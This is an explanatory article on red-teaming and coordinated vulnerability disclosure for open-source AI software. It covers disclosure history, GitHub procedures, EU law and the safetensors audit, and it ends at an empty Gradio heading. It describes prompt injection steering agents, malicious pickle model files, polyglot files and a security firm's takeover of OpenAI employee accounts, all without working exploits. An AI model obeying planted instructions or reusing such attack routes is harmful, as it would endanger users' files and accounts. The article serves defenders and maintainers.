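# Independent red-teaming and coordinated vulnerability disclosure for unaudited open-source AI software

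## Open-source AI software and what outside testing adds

Open-source AI software is publicly available code for running, serving, connecting or training AI models. The term excludes the models themselves, whose learned parameters (the "weights") the software loads from separate files. Small communities write much of this code, and people often install it before anyone outside the project has tried to break it, on machines that hold their mail, documents and payment details. In red-teaming, testers act as an adversary with a goal, such as reading another user's files, and attack the code, its configuration and the model's behaviour together. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately so that the project can prepare a fix before the details become public.

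A maintainer is someone with authority to accept changes to a project and publish releases. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. The finder is the person, team or automated system that discovers and reports it. Software is unaudited until qualified people independent of the project have examined it for security, so a program with a large test suite and a million users may still be unaudited. A model flaw is any unwanted behaviour of a model, or of a system built on one, whether or not it breaks a security rule. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice has a model flaw but usually no vulnerability.

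### What the software can reach

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 GitHub projects for *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* and sorted each by its main function. More than half (373) were for agent orchestration, which lets a model carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent typically runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Depending on which tools that person has switched on, it can read and change files, run shell commands, send messages and use saved passwords. It also takes in text from web pages and emails, and a stranger may be able to steer it by planting instructions in that text, an attack called prompt injection.

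Another 149 projects serve models, meaning they load a model and answer requests for it over a network. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a server without a login lets an intruder use up costly processor time and copy or tamper with the models. Workflow platforms let users chain steps together in a web page. Some allow steps to contain code, so a stranger can run programs on the host if the platform has no login. Gateways forward requests from a single address to many model providers. They hold the keys to paid accounts, and if a gateway library contains malicious code, every request passes through it.

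Chat interfaces store conversations and uploads, often along with a provider's key. The sample includes only 21 training libraries and general platforms combined, but training libraries load models and add-ons made by strangers. With some file formats, loading the file can run code hidden in it.

Most of these defects are of familiar types. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories mentioning language-model components that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding error. Injection (the program executes input from outside) and unsafe deserialization (it rebuilds live objects from an untrusted file) were among the most common errors.

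An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability that lists the affected software and versions and what users should do. A CVE identifier is the standard catalogue number of a published vulnerability, and scanners and patching systems use it to recognise the vulnerability. A severity score rates how much harm a vulnerability could do and how easily, usually from 0 to 10 with a label from low to critical.

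Shifat and colleagues found that, by their count, roughly two thirds of the advisories were labeled High or Critical. These labels warrant some caution. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) warn in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations, that outsiders cannot see how a given user has set the software up, and that AI tools tend to inflate severity. Advisories also have no field for the model's part in an attack. When Shifat and colleagues annotated 100 of them by hand, they marked 20 percent as excessive agency (the model has more freedom to act than is safe) and 18 percent as prompt injection. A tester who looks only for coding errors can miss how an attacker would reach them.

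### Published code and reviewed code

Public access to open-source code doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed it. Eric Raymond made the classic argument that openness helps people find and fix bugs. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel. He reasoned that each additional user stresses the program in a different way and brings different tools to it, so a bug that is hard for the author is probably easy for someone else. He had in mind a large base of co-developers, people interested enough to use the software, learn how it works and attempt repairs.

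*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, asks how many of the people who can read open-source code will actually do so, and how many are experienced and clever enough to find its bugs.

Users complain about ordinary bugs, but only a person trying to abuse a program will notice a missing permission check, because the program still works. Felivel Camilo and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser project, with 703 vulnerabilities that surfaced after release. According to the abstract in RIT's *Publications*, the association was weak, and the files with the highest density of bugs were not those with the highest density of vulnerabilities.

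An RIT team tested Linus's Law in 2014 using 159,254 Chromium code reviews. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had helped fix vulnerabilities before. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites earlier research in which files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as files that fewer developers had changed.

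Busy files are probably busy because they are complicated or important, so these findings don't prove that having more people look at code makes it less secure. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) notes that widely used packages often contain more *reported* flaws, which may only mean that more people looked for them. The findings do weaken the case for judging security by the number of people involved. A user can learn very little from a project's stars or list of contributors about whether anyone with security experience has read the code.

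Young projects fit Raymond's conditions least well. According to an essay published by Microsoft, Linus's law implicitly assumes that code changes do not introduce new problems too quickly. In Dong and colleagues' sample, the number of new projects rose from 124 in 2023 to 262 in 2025, and the first quarter of 2026 added another 148. Of the 73 that appeared in February 2026, 36 resembled OpenClaw, an agent program that was the subject of a series of security advisories that year. Research on the Apache web server in RIT's list found that a change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability when its author was new to the code, as nearly everyone is in a six-month-old project.

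Vulnerabilities in open-source code can go unnoticed for years. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 698 Python packages in which vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface, and many AI projects are younger than that. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reports that OpenAI and a team of researchers found a severe flaw that had been in PHP, a widely used web programming language, since 2014.

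### What a project's own tests leave out

A maintainer's tests check that the software does what the maintainer expects. If the maintainer of an agent program believes that only the user's own browser can reach its control page, the tests will send requests from that browser, and they will pass. The maintainer won't test requests from other sources, because they believe such requests can't reach the page.

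TechBeacon's *3 application security fundamentals every developer should know* reports on a contest in which teams built an application and then attacked one another's. Across 94 entries, the attackers produced 866 exploits, which traced to 182 vulnerabilities. Builders misunderstood a concept or got a complicated part subtly wrong more often than they made simple mistakes. People can hardly write a test for something they have misunderstood.

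Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) call code review by colleagues effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but observe that many open-source projects that require it still face large numbers of vulnerabilities after release. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) suggests part of the reason. In this experiment, researchers gave 150 developers a code change with two planted flaws, one that exposed sensitive data and one that protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be broken. Among 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 3 percent found the exposed data and 21 percent found the bad algorithm. One of them, who missed the algorithm, explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Among 41 reviewers asked to look for security problems, 46 percent found the exposed data and 61 percent found the algorithm. Adding a security checklist made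 no significant difference.

This result both supports and complicates the argument for independence. None of the reviewers had written the code, so being outsiders helped little by itself, and most of the benefit came from the instruction to look for problems. A maintainer would probably benefit from spending a week attacking their own program. But 39 percent of the instructed reviewers still missed the broken algorithm, mostly, by their own account, because they lacked knowledge or experience. An outsider with a different background can sometimes supply what an instruction cannot, and a second outsider may know something the first does not.

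Independence also matters to people who will never read the code. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that publishing the code lets users hire an evaluator they choose, or several teams that work separately, so that nobody has to rely on a single party's verdict. Open code permits independent review, which seems to be the stronger part of the "many eyes" argument, although somebody still has to arrange that review.

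### Scanning, audits, red-teaming and bounties

Projects call themselves "tested" on the strength of very different activities.

| Method | Who does it | Main cost | What it covers | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Anyone with the tool, maintainers included | Licence or computing time, and hours spent sorting false alarms | Whatever the tool can recognise, often across the whole code | The tool recognised nothing |
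| Audit | Named specialists on commission | A fee for a limited period | Parts of the system agreed beforehand | Those specialists found nothing in those parts in that time |
| Red-teaming | Testers playing an adversary | Skilled labour and a realistic test installation | Routes to a chosen goal through code, configuration and model behaviour | The testers did not reach the goal by the routes they tried |
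| Bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for valid reports) | Anyone who takes up the offer | Rewards, and the labour of judging reports | Whatever the finders choose to look at | Nobody reported anything, perhaps because nobody looked |

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that these methods are poor substitutes for one another. The study compared four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system of nearly four million lines. Tools that scan the source code for suspicious patterns found 823 vulnerabilities. People improvising attacks on the running system, the closest of the four techniques to red-teaming, found 185. Systematic manual testing against a published security standard found 37, and tools that send automatic inputs to the running system found 23. Among the more severe vulnerabilities,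 improvised attacks found 165 and source-scanning tools found 142.

The other techniques caught only one of the source scanners' 823 findings, but together they produced 210 that the scanners missed, so a clean source scan would not have ruled those out. Manual work was at least as productive per hour as the tools. However, the study covered only one Java web application, OpenMRS, and few small projects could fund the work it required, which was eleven months of full-time and twenty months of part-time work by graduate students, plus the coursework of a large class.

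Those scanners also belong to an earlier generation. Dong and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to search other projects for the same mistake as a published vulnerability, even when the code is written differently. In their benchmark, 24 of the tool's 31 candidates were real. By contrast, one of the scanners that Elder and colleagues ran against the live system raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. Even with better tools, someone must still triage each report by deciding whether it is valid, new, in scope and urgent. Aniszczyk and colleagues put the time a developer needs to review and evaluate one report at one to eight hours.

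In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public bug bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. In their model, each bug a researcher finds multiplies the chance of finding another by a constant factor β below 1, so P(k+1) = β × P(k). Each person therefore stops finding bugs fairly soon, but a programme's total grows faster than the number of people who join it. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, a rate at which the tenth week would bring about 40 percent as many as the first. Part of the fall came from researchers leaving for newer programmes, so a lack of new reports after a year is weak evidence that the software is sound.

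### Two objections

Testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that none remain. Maillart and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone with enough resources can always find more vulnerabilities. What, then, does a project gain by fixing thirty flaws when the total is unknown?

How much the fixes help depends on whether attackers would have found the same thirty flaws. If every searcher finds different flaws, the fixes barely slow an attacker down. The theory that Maillart and colleagues test supports this possibility, since it holds that each researcher has a unique mix of skills and mindset. The tiny overlap in the OpenMRS study also supports it, although that was overlap between techniques, not between two people using the same one. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for AI-assisted searching, in which a dozen people report the same problem at around the same time because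 they are running the same tools. These duplicate reports are a nuisance for maintainers, but they are also a good reason to expect early testing to help, since an attacker with those tools would probably find the same flaws. This account is based on maintainers' experience rather than a measured rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It does suggest testing first with the tools attackers are most likely to use. Because young programs change so fast, a clean result means little unless it is reported with the version, scope and date.

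The other worry is that testing informs attackers. An older form of this objection was aimed at open code itself. *Mining Threat Intelligence about Open-Source Projects and Libraries from Code Repository Issues* (2018) describes the claim by advocates of closed software that publishing source code helps intruders, and contrasts it with Kerckhoffs's law, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Attackers already have an open-source project's code, so the project has no secret design for testing to expose.

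Attackers do not have the testers' findings, which would help them. Aniszczyk and colleagues concede that a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a reported vulnerability is real, is as useful to bad actors as to the people writing the fix. Dong and colleagues demonstrate a less obvious risk. Their tool started from a public disclosure about LLaMA-Factory, a training library, and found a similar flaw in ms-swift, a separate project that does a comparable job. An attacker could do the same, so one project's advisory can endanger users of similar projects even after all its own users have updated. But leaving the flaws unfound would not protect anyone, because attackers can search for them too. The objection that findings help attackers applies mainly to careless publication, and it bears on who learns of a finding, how early and in how much detail.

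## How coordinated disclosure developed and how it works

Anyone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell and when. Maintainers have often fixed flaws without announcing them, a practice called silent fixing. Some finders immediately publish everything they know, whether or not a fix exists, which is called full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the finder and the maintainer keep the flaw private only for an agreed period, called the embargo.

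### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988 a self-spreading program disabled much of the early internet, and the US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Finders reported flaws to CERT/CC, which passed them on to the manufacturers, and the public heard about a flaw only after a fix existed. Manufacturers had no deadline, and some did not act on reports for a very long time. Finders who lost patience began posting full details on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993.

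Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, defended full disclosure in a 2007 essay, calling it "a damned good idea". He argued that companies had ignored private reports because a flaw nobody knew about cost them nothing, and that they began fixing flaws only when publicity made neglect expensive. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, had made the opposite case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He pointed to that year's worms, which used flaws that finders had already published along with working attack code. Culp objected to publishing attack instructions while most users had yet to install the fix, but not to announcing that a flaw existed.

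Much of the quarrel was about whether manufacturers would repair flaws that outsiders couldn't see. CERT/CC changed its policy in October 2000 to publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available, except in unusual circumstances. A deadline gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw but doesn't let them postpone publication indefinitely.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether deadlines speed up repairs. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security news site, to model how long manufacturers took to release a patch. Disclosure multiplied the hazard rate, the chance that a manufacturer who hasn't yet released a patch will do so at a given moment, by nearly two and a half. To illustrate with invented numbers, raising the chance of a patch on any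 given day from 2 percent to 5 percent would cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Open-source suppliers patched faster than closed-source ones, and suppliers patched severe flaws faster than less severe ones.

The study did not randomize which flaws were disclosed, so some of the effect could come from finders publishing when they knew a patch was close. It also measured patches rather than attacks, and a faster patch may not justify disclosure if attackers use the published details before the patch is released. The result may not hold for small AI projects, because publicity works by pushing a company to move staff onto a problem, which a volunteer with a day job may be unable to do.

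Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the familiar disclosure deadline after its launch in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained in public. Project Zero then added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly ready. Since 2021, if a patch arrives within the 90 days, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it. The deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using. In July 2025 the team also began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which product the report concerned and when the deadline would fall. The trial was meant to tell projects that depend on the product that a fix was on its way.

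Two international standards cover the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, deals with the parts outsiders see, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, deals with the work inside the organisation, from checking a report to releasing the fix. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is probably more useful for a small project, because much of it concerns what to do when somebody doesn't answer or the parties can't agree on a disclosure date.

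Some people still defend silent fixing. Linus Torvalds said in 2008 that he considered security bugs to be normal bugs and saw no reason to announce them as something special. In open-source projects, silent fixing mainly keeps the information from users, who have no reason to hurry an update that looks routine. Announcing a fix does draw attackers' attention, but the fix is already visible in the public code, and an attacker who reads it can work out what was wrong with the old version.

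### A report on GitHub, from policy to credit

Most small AI projects keep their code on GitHub, which provides tools for nearly every stage of the process. A maintainer starts by adding a file called SECURITY.md, which should state which versions receive fixes, where to send a private report and how soon the finder can expect an answer. It can also include a safe harbour, a promise that testers who follow stated rules will not face legal action or account restrictions. The maintainer must separately switch on private vulnerability reporting in the project's settings. Many never do, and a finder who sees no private channel may describe the flaw in a public issue, where attackers can read it. The finder can more safely open an issue asking only for a private contact.

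If a project has private reporting turned on, the finder fills in a form that GitHub turns into a draft advisory, which only the finder and the maintainers can see. A good report gives the affected versions, what an attacker could gain and a proof of concept small enough for a volunteer to run easily. It also states when the finder intends to publish, because a date first mentioned weeks later looks like a threat. The finder should test only on their own installation, since trying the flaw on someone else's server may be a crime even with good intentions.

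Next, a maintainer should confirm that a person has read the report. If about a week passes without a reply, the finder can write again and try other routes, such as the email address attached to recent code changes or the contact listed for the package. After that, the finder can ask a coordinator to step in. CERT/CC still does this work, though it may hear little back. One of its notes, written by Timur Snoke, describes a flaw in libheif, an open-source library that reads and writes HEIF images, the format iPhones use for photographs. CERT/CC notified the project on 15 December 2025 and still had no statement from it when it updated the note on 20 January 2026, although a libheif developer had written the fix and version 1.21.0 contained it. A maintainer who doesn't reply to the coordinator may still be working on the flaw, so a finder should check the public code before assuming neglect.

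If the deadline passes with no fix, the finder can publish. Users then need to know which versions are affected and how to protect themselves, for instance by switching off a feature, but they don't need a working attack.

Triage is where disagreement usually starts. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, trace a flaw in Glances, a system-monitoring program, that a user reported in February 2017. The maintainers accepted it, scheduled a repair for the next version, and then put it off through release after release until July 2021. They knew about the flaw the whole time and kept ranking other work above it. A finder who thinks a maintainer has misjudged a report can explain which security rule the flaw breaks, or ask a coordinator for a second opinion. (Reports about a model's behaviour often stall here, since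 there may be no faulty line of code to point at.)

Maintainers can repair the flaw out of public view in a temporary private copy of the project, which they open from the draft advisory. GitHub keeps automated testing services out of these copies for secrecy, so somebody has to run the tests by hand when the project is already in a hurry. Fixes written this way can easily be incomplete, though this also happens with fixes written in public. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3949 (GCVE-0-2026-3949)* (2026) describes another libheif flaw, which let a crafted file make the program read memory it shouldn't. The patch added a check, but according to Rathi (2026), in a Red Hat bug report, the check contained an arithmetic error that let a crafted file past it, and the project closed the issue without testing that edge case. A second repair followed in version 1.22.0. Maintainers should ask the finder to try the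 patch before release, since the finder has already built a test that triggers the flaw and is well placed to catch such mistakes.

The maintainer can request a CVE identifier from the same draft. GitHub is authorised to assign these identifiers and usually reviews a request within three days. The identifier can stay reserved, with no details attached, until the project publishes. The record finally goes to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which received the record for *CVE-2026-32882* (2026), for example, from GitHub on 19 May 2026. Maintainers sometimes skip requesting an identifier because the flaw seems minor or the paperwork pointless. A finder who disagrees can ask another authorised organisation for one, preferably after telling the project.

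The maintainer then merges the fix, releases a new version and publishes the advisory, ideally within the same hour. Once the fix is public, anyone can find the vulnerability by comparing the old and new code, and AI tools have made this much quicker. A late advisory therefore gives attackers time to exploit the vulnerability before users know they need to update.

Publishing the advisory doesn't immediately alert everyone who uses the package, because GitHub's automatic alerts depend on advisories it has reviewed and matched to packages and version ranges. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured the wait for that review. It averaged 35 days for advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025. For 468 more recent advisories whose fixes had some link to AI coding agents, it averaged 22 days, close to the 19 days for other advisories from the same months.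 The researchers attribute nearly 8 days of the 13-day drop to more advisories beginning on GitHub and fewer reaching it through the National Vulnerability Database, which gives maintainers a good reason to publish on GitHub directly. The wait fell even though GitHub added 10,492 advisories to its reviewed collection in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

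Finally, the advisory should credit the finder. When a project has no bounty, credit may be the finder's only reward. Volunteers who write fixes seem to deserve credit as much as finders do. In its libheif note, CERT/CC thanks both the reporter, Maor Caplan, and Dirk Farin, who wrote the fix. GitHub lets a maintainer credit people in different roles, and each person must accept the credit before it appears.

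Coordinated disclosure worked at a reasonable speed for Chainlit, an open-source framework for building chatbots. According to The Hacker News, Zafran Security reported two flaws to the project on 23 November 2025. One let a logged-in user read any file that the server program could read, including files with keys to cloud accounts. The other let a user make the server send requests to internal systems, if the installation used a particular database component. Chainlit fixed both flaws in version 2.9.4, released on 24 December, 31 days after the report. That was within the 45 days CERT/CC allows and about a third of the 90 days Project Zero allows.

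Zafran kept the details private while the project worked on a fix. A month was a long time for those servers to remain exposed, given that the framework had 7.3 million downloads by the time of the article. Both flaws have 2026 identifiers (CVE-2026-22218 and CVE-2026-22219), which suggests that the public records came after the December release, so anyone who relied on a scanner to flag urgent updates probably got no warning on Christmas Eve.

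### Flaws that several projects share

Chainlit's maintainers could fix their own code, but many flaws sit in libraries that other projects include. With those, the projects whose users are at risk have to rely on the library's maintainers for a fix. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that a huge number of programs use to decode audio and video. JFrog lists vLLM, a widely used model server, among the projects that inherited the flaw. Most of these projects had no way of detecting it themselves.

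The finder should normally report such a flaw first to the library's maintainers, who can repair it at the source. If only the maintainers know, attackers can read the patch on publication day while every project that uses the library is just starting to respond. But if fifty projects know in advance, one of them will probably leak the flaw. Linux distributions handle this with a closed mailing list that accepts embargoes of at most 14 days, which limits how long members must keep a flaw secret. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can also contact the affected projects and hold them to a common disclosure date.

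Copied code makes affected projects even harder to identify. If developers pasted a function from another project into a training library, no dependency list records it, and maintainers may not know that both projects share a flaw.

Even after the library publishes a fix, each project that uses it has to pass the fix on. In the summer of 2026, several products published their own notices for flaws in libheif. *HEIF Heist*, a summary by Hacktron, the security company that attacked many of them, links to separate notices for Discourse (forum software), Next.js (a framework for building websites) and GitHub's enterprise product. Discourse told people who run their own forums to rebuild the installation, Next.js stopped processing images in one of the affected formats, and the image library sharp shipped a newer libheif. Sharp's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, lowered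 the severity from Critical to High because sharp has no networking features of its own. A user who runs three of these products gets three notices, perhaps with different numbers and ratings, for what may be the same error.

Big organisations are also slow to release fixes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a severe Linux kernel flaw that the kernel's developers fixed in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable, with fixes in progress.

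### libheif and the fix that nobody labelled

In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron's researchers describe how a missed libheif fix helped them get into OpenAI employees' accounts. OpenAI's help forum ran on Discourse, which passed certain uploaded images to libheif. On 23 July 2026, Hacktron asked an AI model to inspect the copy of libheif in Discourse's standard installation package, and the model identified missing security fixes. By 25 July, the team could run its own code on the forum's server. From there, it used a separate weakness in OpenAI's login system to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

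According to Hacktron, libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before, but nobody had marked the change as a security fix or given it a CVE identifier. Discourse built its package on Debian, a Linux distribution that keeps old library versions in its stable releases and adds only selected fixes, a practice called backporting. Debian's maintainers choose which fixes to backport partly by following published vulnerabilities. Hacktron suggests that this fix may not have reached them in time because it lacked a security label.

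In *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, Patrick Cornelißen (2026) checked the account against the published advisories and reached a different conclusion. He identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, which was published on 19 May 2026 and fixed in libheif 1.22.0. If he is right, the flaw had an identifier two months before the attack, and Debian released its patch on 8 August, 81 days after the CVE was published.

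The two accounts may concern different defects, and the records don't show whether they do. NVD describes CVE-2026-32882 as an over-read, in which the program reads past the end of a block of memory, whereas Hacktron says the flaw it describes also allowed writing. If Hacktron is right, the people who needed to copy the finished fix didn't find it because the flaw had no identifier, but if Cornelißen is right, the fix arrived late even though the flaw had one.

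Another obstacle was the library's location. Cornelißen points out that libheif was not in Discourse's own list of dependencies, because it came in with another image program and the Debian base system. A scan of that list would have found nothing under either account, since an identifier helps only if the scan covers the place where the library is installed.

OpenAI and Discourse both made repairs quickly once the problem was reported. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first submission. Hacktron reported to Discourse on a Saturday, and Discourse replied on Sunday and delivered a fix on Monday that also isolated image processing from the rest of the forum. The testing is harder to defend. OpenAI said that its bounty programme had explicitly excluded the Discourse-hosted forum and that the $6,500 reward covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. Hacktron had also taken over an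 employee's account to demonstrate the problem, although it says it avoided reading internal code. A safe harbour protects people who stay within its rules, so a small team that copied this approach elsewhere could face serious legal trouble.

libheif has plenty of other repairs without CVE numbers. Debian gives such flaws placeholder names so that its own staff can follow them. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-1F4FF2* is one, and the page says that the name is "not for external reference", so other organisations' scanners have nothing to match. Some of Debian's other placeholders do carry a GitHub advisory number, which helps tools that read GitHub's database. On 21 November 2026 the package page from Debian still counted 67 open security issues for libheif in Debian 12.

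### Why some notices take years

Sridharkumar and colleagues studied old cases where the gap between a repair and its public record was extreme. They began with 257,435 entries in the National Vulnerability Database published from 1999 to 2024, and found that 20,951 had a trace on GitHub older than the entry. For 3,228 of these, about 15 percent, the earliest trace was at least a year older. They then read through the history of 94 such cases, spending around three hours on each.

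In the median case, developers patched the flaw within 9 days of the report, and 619 days passed before the public entry appeared. The 619-day figure is partly due to the study's design, because the team had picked cases with a gap of a year or more. It is more surprising that developers often wrote the patch quickly even when the public entry was badly delayed.

Each case could have several causes. In 65 of the 94, the project had fixed the flaw but the database entry came much later. This category is the least informative because the researchers usually found no discussion that explained the delay. They suggest silent fixes or slow reporting as possible reasons. In 27 cases, maintainers had misjudged the report or put other work first, as with Glances. In 16, the project had become inactive. In 10, the first fix was incomplete, and in 8, the developers couldn't agree on how to repair the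 flaw.

Lack of time or people explained only 4 cases, and lack of expertise explained 2. These numbers seem low for volunteer projects and are probably undercounts, since the researchers could count only reasons that somebody had written down, and most overworked maintainers presumably just don't reply. One maintainer of Etherpad, a shared text editor, did reply, writing, "I'm not clever enough to resolve this. I need someone with expertise to help!" The patch took 17 months, and disclosure took another 13.

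The study also treats the database entry as the moment of disclosure, although many of the flaws had been reported in public GitHub issues from the start and were never under embargo. Attackers could read those issues while users who relied on scanners were still waiting for a database entry. In 6 cases the developers patched the flaw only after the entry appeared, on average 125 days later, which is what critics of full disclosure fear most.

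The sample ends in 2024 and covers open-source software of every kind, so it does not show how young AI projects behave today. But the most common delay is also the easiest to prevent, because once a fix exists, requesting an identifier and publishing an advisory takes perhaps an hour.

### What European law now requires

Until recently, almost all of this was voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes part of it compulsory for products with digital elements, including software sold on its own. Under the timetable adopted in October 2024, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

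Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that a malicious actor is already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. All three reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but manufacturers have a month to send the final report.

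An ordinary report from a well-meaning finder doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. Zafran's message to Chainlit, for example, would not have triggered it by itself, because Zafran was testing in good faith and nobody had reported an attack. Embargoes therefore remain possible under the new law. The duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones.

The regulation mostly doesn't apply to volunteers. It covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and people who contribute code to someone else's project take on no duties. Publishing a program for free or accepting donations without intending to make a profit isn't commercial, but charging for the program is, as is charging more for technical support than it costs to provide. A hobby project that adds a paid edition could therefore become a manufacturer's product without anyone noticing.

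A company that builds an open-source agent program into a product it sells is the manufacturer of that product, and it must report exploited flaws even when they come from the open-source component. From December 2027, it must also tell the component's maintainers about any vulnerability it finds there and share the code of any fix it has written. This could help small projects, but it could also lead many companies to send the same maintainer the same report.

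Open-source software stewards fall between the volunteers and the manufacturers. They are legal persons, such as foundations, that give sustained support to particular open-source programs intended for commercial use without being their manufacturers. A steward must have a documented security policy, encourage people to report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. The regulation exempts stewards from fines, while a manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Read literally, the article on stewards applies only from December 2027, so their duties before then are less clear.

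Dozens of security specialists criticised the 24-hour rule in an open letter in October 2023, well before it took effect. They warned that it would give governments a store of unpatched vulnerabilities that spies and criminals would want to steal and that governments might be tempted to exploit themselves. The final text allows a national team to delay passing a report on to others in exceptional circumstances, but it keeps the 24-hour deadline, so a manufacturer may still have to tell the authorities about a flaw before it knows how to fix it.

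## Early audits and attacks on machine-learning software, 2022 to 2025

Security specialists already knew that opening a model file could run a program hidden inside it, one of the worst dangers in machine-learning software.

### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, saved them with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions, including ones that delete files or start other programs. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, so an attacker can use a malicious model to take control of a computer before the user runs the model.

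Pickle poses little risk to people who load only their own files, but researchers had begun to load each other's. Anyone can upload a model to the Hub, a website run by Hugging Face. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by the research group EleutherAI, says that security people knew about the danger but many people in machine learning did not. Hugging Face was checking uploaded PyTorch files, but the post says the company could at best flag those that looked suspicious.

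Hugging Face began safetensors in 2022 to get rid of the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header listing each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers, and the format has no instructions for calling functions. The files also load much faster, which gave people who weren't worried about security a reason to switch.

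### The safetensors audit

Before making safetensors their default format, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the model developer Stability AI commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits, a security company in New York. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent two person-weeks, from 20 to 24 March 2023, examining one fixed version of the code. They ran scanning tools, read the code by hand and wrote tests that saved random data and checked that it loaded unchanged.

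The auditors made ten findings and rated none High. One of the three Medium findings was that a file could carry extra data after its last tensor and still count as valid. An attacker could therefore build a file that one program would load as a harmless model and another program would load as a different, malicious one. The auditors demonstrated this technique by publishing their report as a file that opens as both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

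Another Medium-severity finding concerned the project's own tests. They covered over 87 percent of the lines in the main library, which the auditors considered sufficient, but very few of them used malformed files, even though the format was meant to make files from untrusted sources safe to open.

By 26 April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth concerned empty tensors. Hugging Face began rejecting them, but reversed the change after finding that PyTorch and other libraries produce models containing them.

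The auditors marked one finding as resolved although some danger remained. The project's script for converting old PyTorch files into safetensors had to load the old file first, so a malicious pickle could run its code during the conversion. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. For the long term, they recommended using PyTorch's restricted loading mode or removing the script. To resolve the finding, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, which the auditors had suggested as a short-term measure.

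A warning may help someone who converts a file at home, but nobody reads it when an automatic service does the conversion. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported in *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* that attackers could abuse the bot that converted models on the Hugging Face Hub. This looks like the risk the auditors had described, although the bot may have had other weaknesses. PyTorch made restricted loading its default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

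EleutherAI said the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That fairly describes the library, but few readers would guess from it that the audit had found a way to run code through the converter in the same repository. Users should read the audit's findings as well as the sponsor's summary.

### The Gradio audit

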